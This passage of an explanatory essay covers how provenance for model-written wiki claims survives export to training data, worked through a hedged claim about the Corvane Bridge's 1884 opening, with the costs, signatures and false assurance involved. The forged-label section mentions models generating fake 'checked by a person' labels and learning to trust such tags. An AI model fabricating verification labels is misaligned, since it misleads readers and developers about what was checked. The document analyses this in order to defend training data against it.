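The checks also differ in strength. The archivist saw the paper but not the second scan, and Model B saw only the second scan. A bare "verified" would hide these differences and the fact that the first wording failed. None of the entries proves that the bridge carried traffic in 1884. If somebody finds an October 1883 newspaper that describes carts crossing it, the quotation will still be accurate, but the date will be wrong.

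### What reaches the training file

Suppose the owner now exports the page as plain text to train a model. Of the entire record, the training file contains only this:

> The Corvane Bridge probably carried its first traffic in autumn 1884.

The engineer's doubt survives because the model put "probably" back into the sentence after the archivist's first check. The source, the checks and the leaflet's descent are gone. An owner who wants to keep more has three main options:

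| Place | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Page header | "Written by a model from a 1931 report; 14 of 17 claims checked by a person" | It doesn't identify the three unchecked claims, and splitting a page separates it from most of the text |
| Separate file | The full record, linked by claim number and a hash of the wording | The model never sees it, and any edit breaks the link |
| Wording of the sentence | "In a 1931 report, an engineer wrote that the Corvane Bridge probably carried its first traffic in autumn 1884, but the toll book for that year is lost." | A later rewrite can remove the qualification, and there is no room for hashes or check results |

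A header works best on short pages. If the training software cuts text into pieces of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token page becomes three pieces and only the first has the header. The software could repeat the header on each piece, but the experiment with documents labelled as false suggests that a general warning has little effect on plausible claims.

OpenWiki stores provenance in a header on each page and in separate files. The header follows the Open Knowledge Format, a convention for sharing knowledge base pages, and lists the page's sources, who or what last changed it, and whether a check has covered all its claims. The separate files hold the individual claims and the exact versions of their evidence. Someone who copies only the pages therefore gets the summary without the details needed to repeat the check.

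A separate file is the best place for the full record because a filter can use it before training to exclude unchecked claims, limit how often one claim appears and remove text derived from a retracted page. If a method like EntiGraph turns the sentence into hundreds of passages, each passage needs to keep claim number 417. When the 1883 newspaper turns up, the developer can then find all the passages and leave them out of the next model's training data.

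The doubt belongs in the sentence itself. There it survives when documents are split into passages and converted to tokens, so the new model at least trains on a sentence that is no more certain than its source. The longer wording in the table takes 28 words instead of 11, so an owner might use it only where the source or the reason for doubt matters. Experiments have not yet shown how much such wording affects what a large model later repeats. But "probably" is still worth including, because leaving it out misreports what the engineer said.

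### Cost, false assurance and forged labels

The record for claim 417 is more than ten times as long as the sentence it describes. Zappa says the effort of writing such detailed records has historically been the obstacle to keeping them, and argues that models have reduced it substantially. Software can also do much of the work with little overhead. In Xue's tests on Wikipedia text, tracking increased storage by 23–33% and slowed processing by 1–19%, depending on the software. It slowed one system by as much as 41% on program code, where the files were quicker to process and tracking took a larger share of the time.

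At two minutes per claim, one person would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work, to check 100,000 claims, but only ten hours to check a random sample of 300. An owner can let software record sources, versions and changes for every claim, and have people check only samples and the claims that many other pages use. The owner should mark the rest "unchecked", which is accurate and takes no extra work.

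Critics can also object that detailed records make a knowledge base look more reliable than it is. Grokipedia's "fact-checked by Grok" label gave false assurance in this way. OpenWiki's "verified" field could do the same, because it can mean that a model rechecked the claims on a model-written page. Naming the checker, the evidence and the result reduces the problem, but only for people who open the record. Readers who see warnings on a few claims may assume that the others are sound, so a page should display how many of its claims nobody has checked.

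Labels are also easy to forge. Anyone can type "checked by a person" above a page, and a model that has seen many such labels may produce one itself. Forging a label would be worthwhile if models learned to rely on it, as one model did in the experiments with tags.

Digital signatures prevent some of this. If the archivist signs a record that contains the hash of the sentence, nobody can change 1884 to 1834 or move the approval to another page without invalidating the signature. But a dishonest publisher can sign false records with a valid key, so developers would also have to decide whose signatures to accept. A missing signature isn't proof of bad faith, because ordinary copying can remove it.

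A model in training can't verify a signature or tell a forged label from a genuine one, so the developer's software has to check beforehand. It should remove every label that arrives with the text, verify the signed records, and then add its own labels. An untrusted page labeled "human-checked" would then enter training as unchecked text, if at all.
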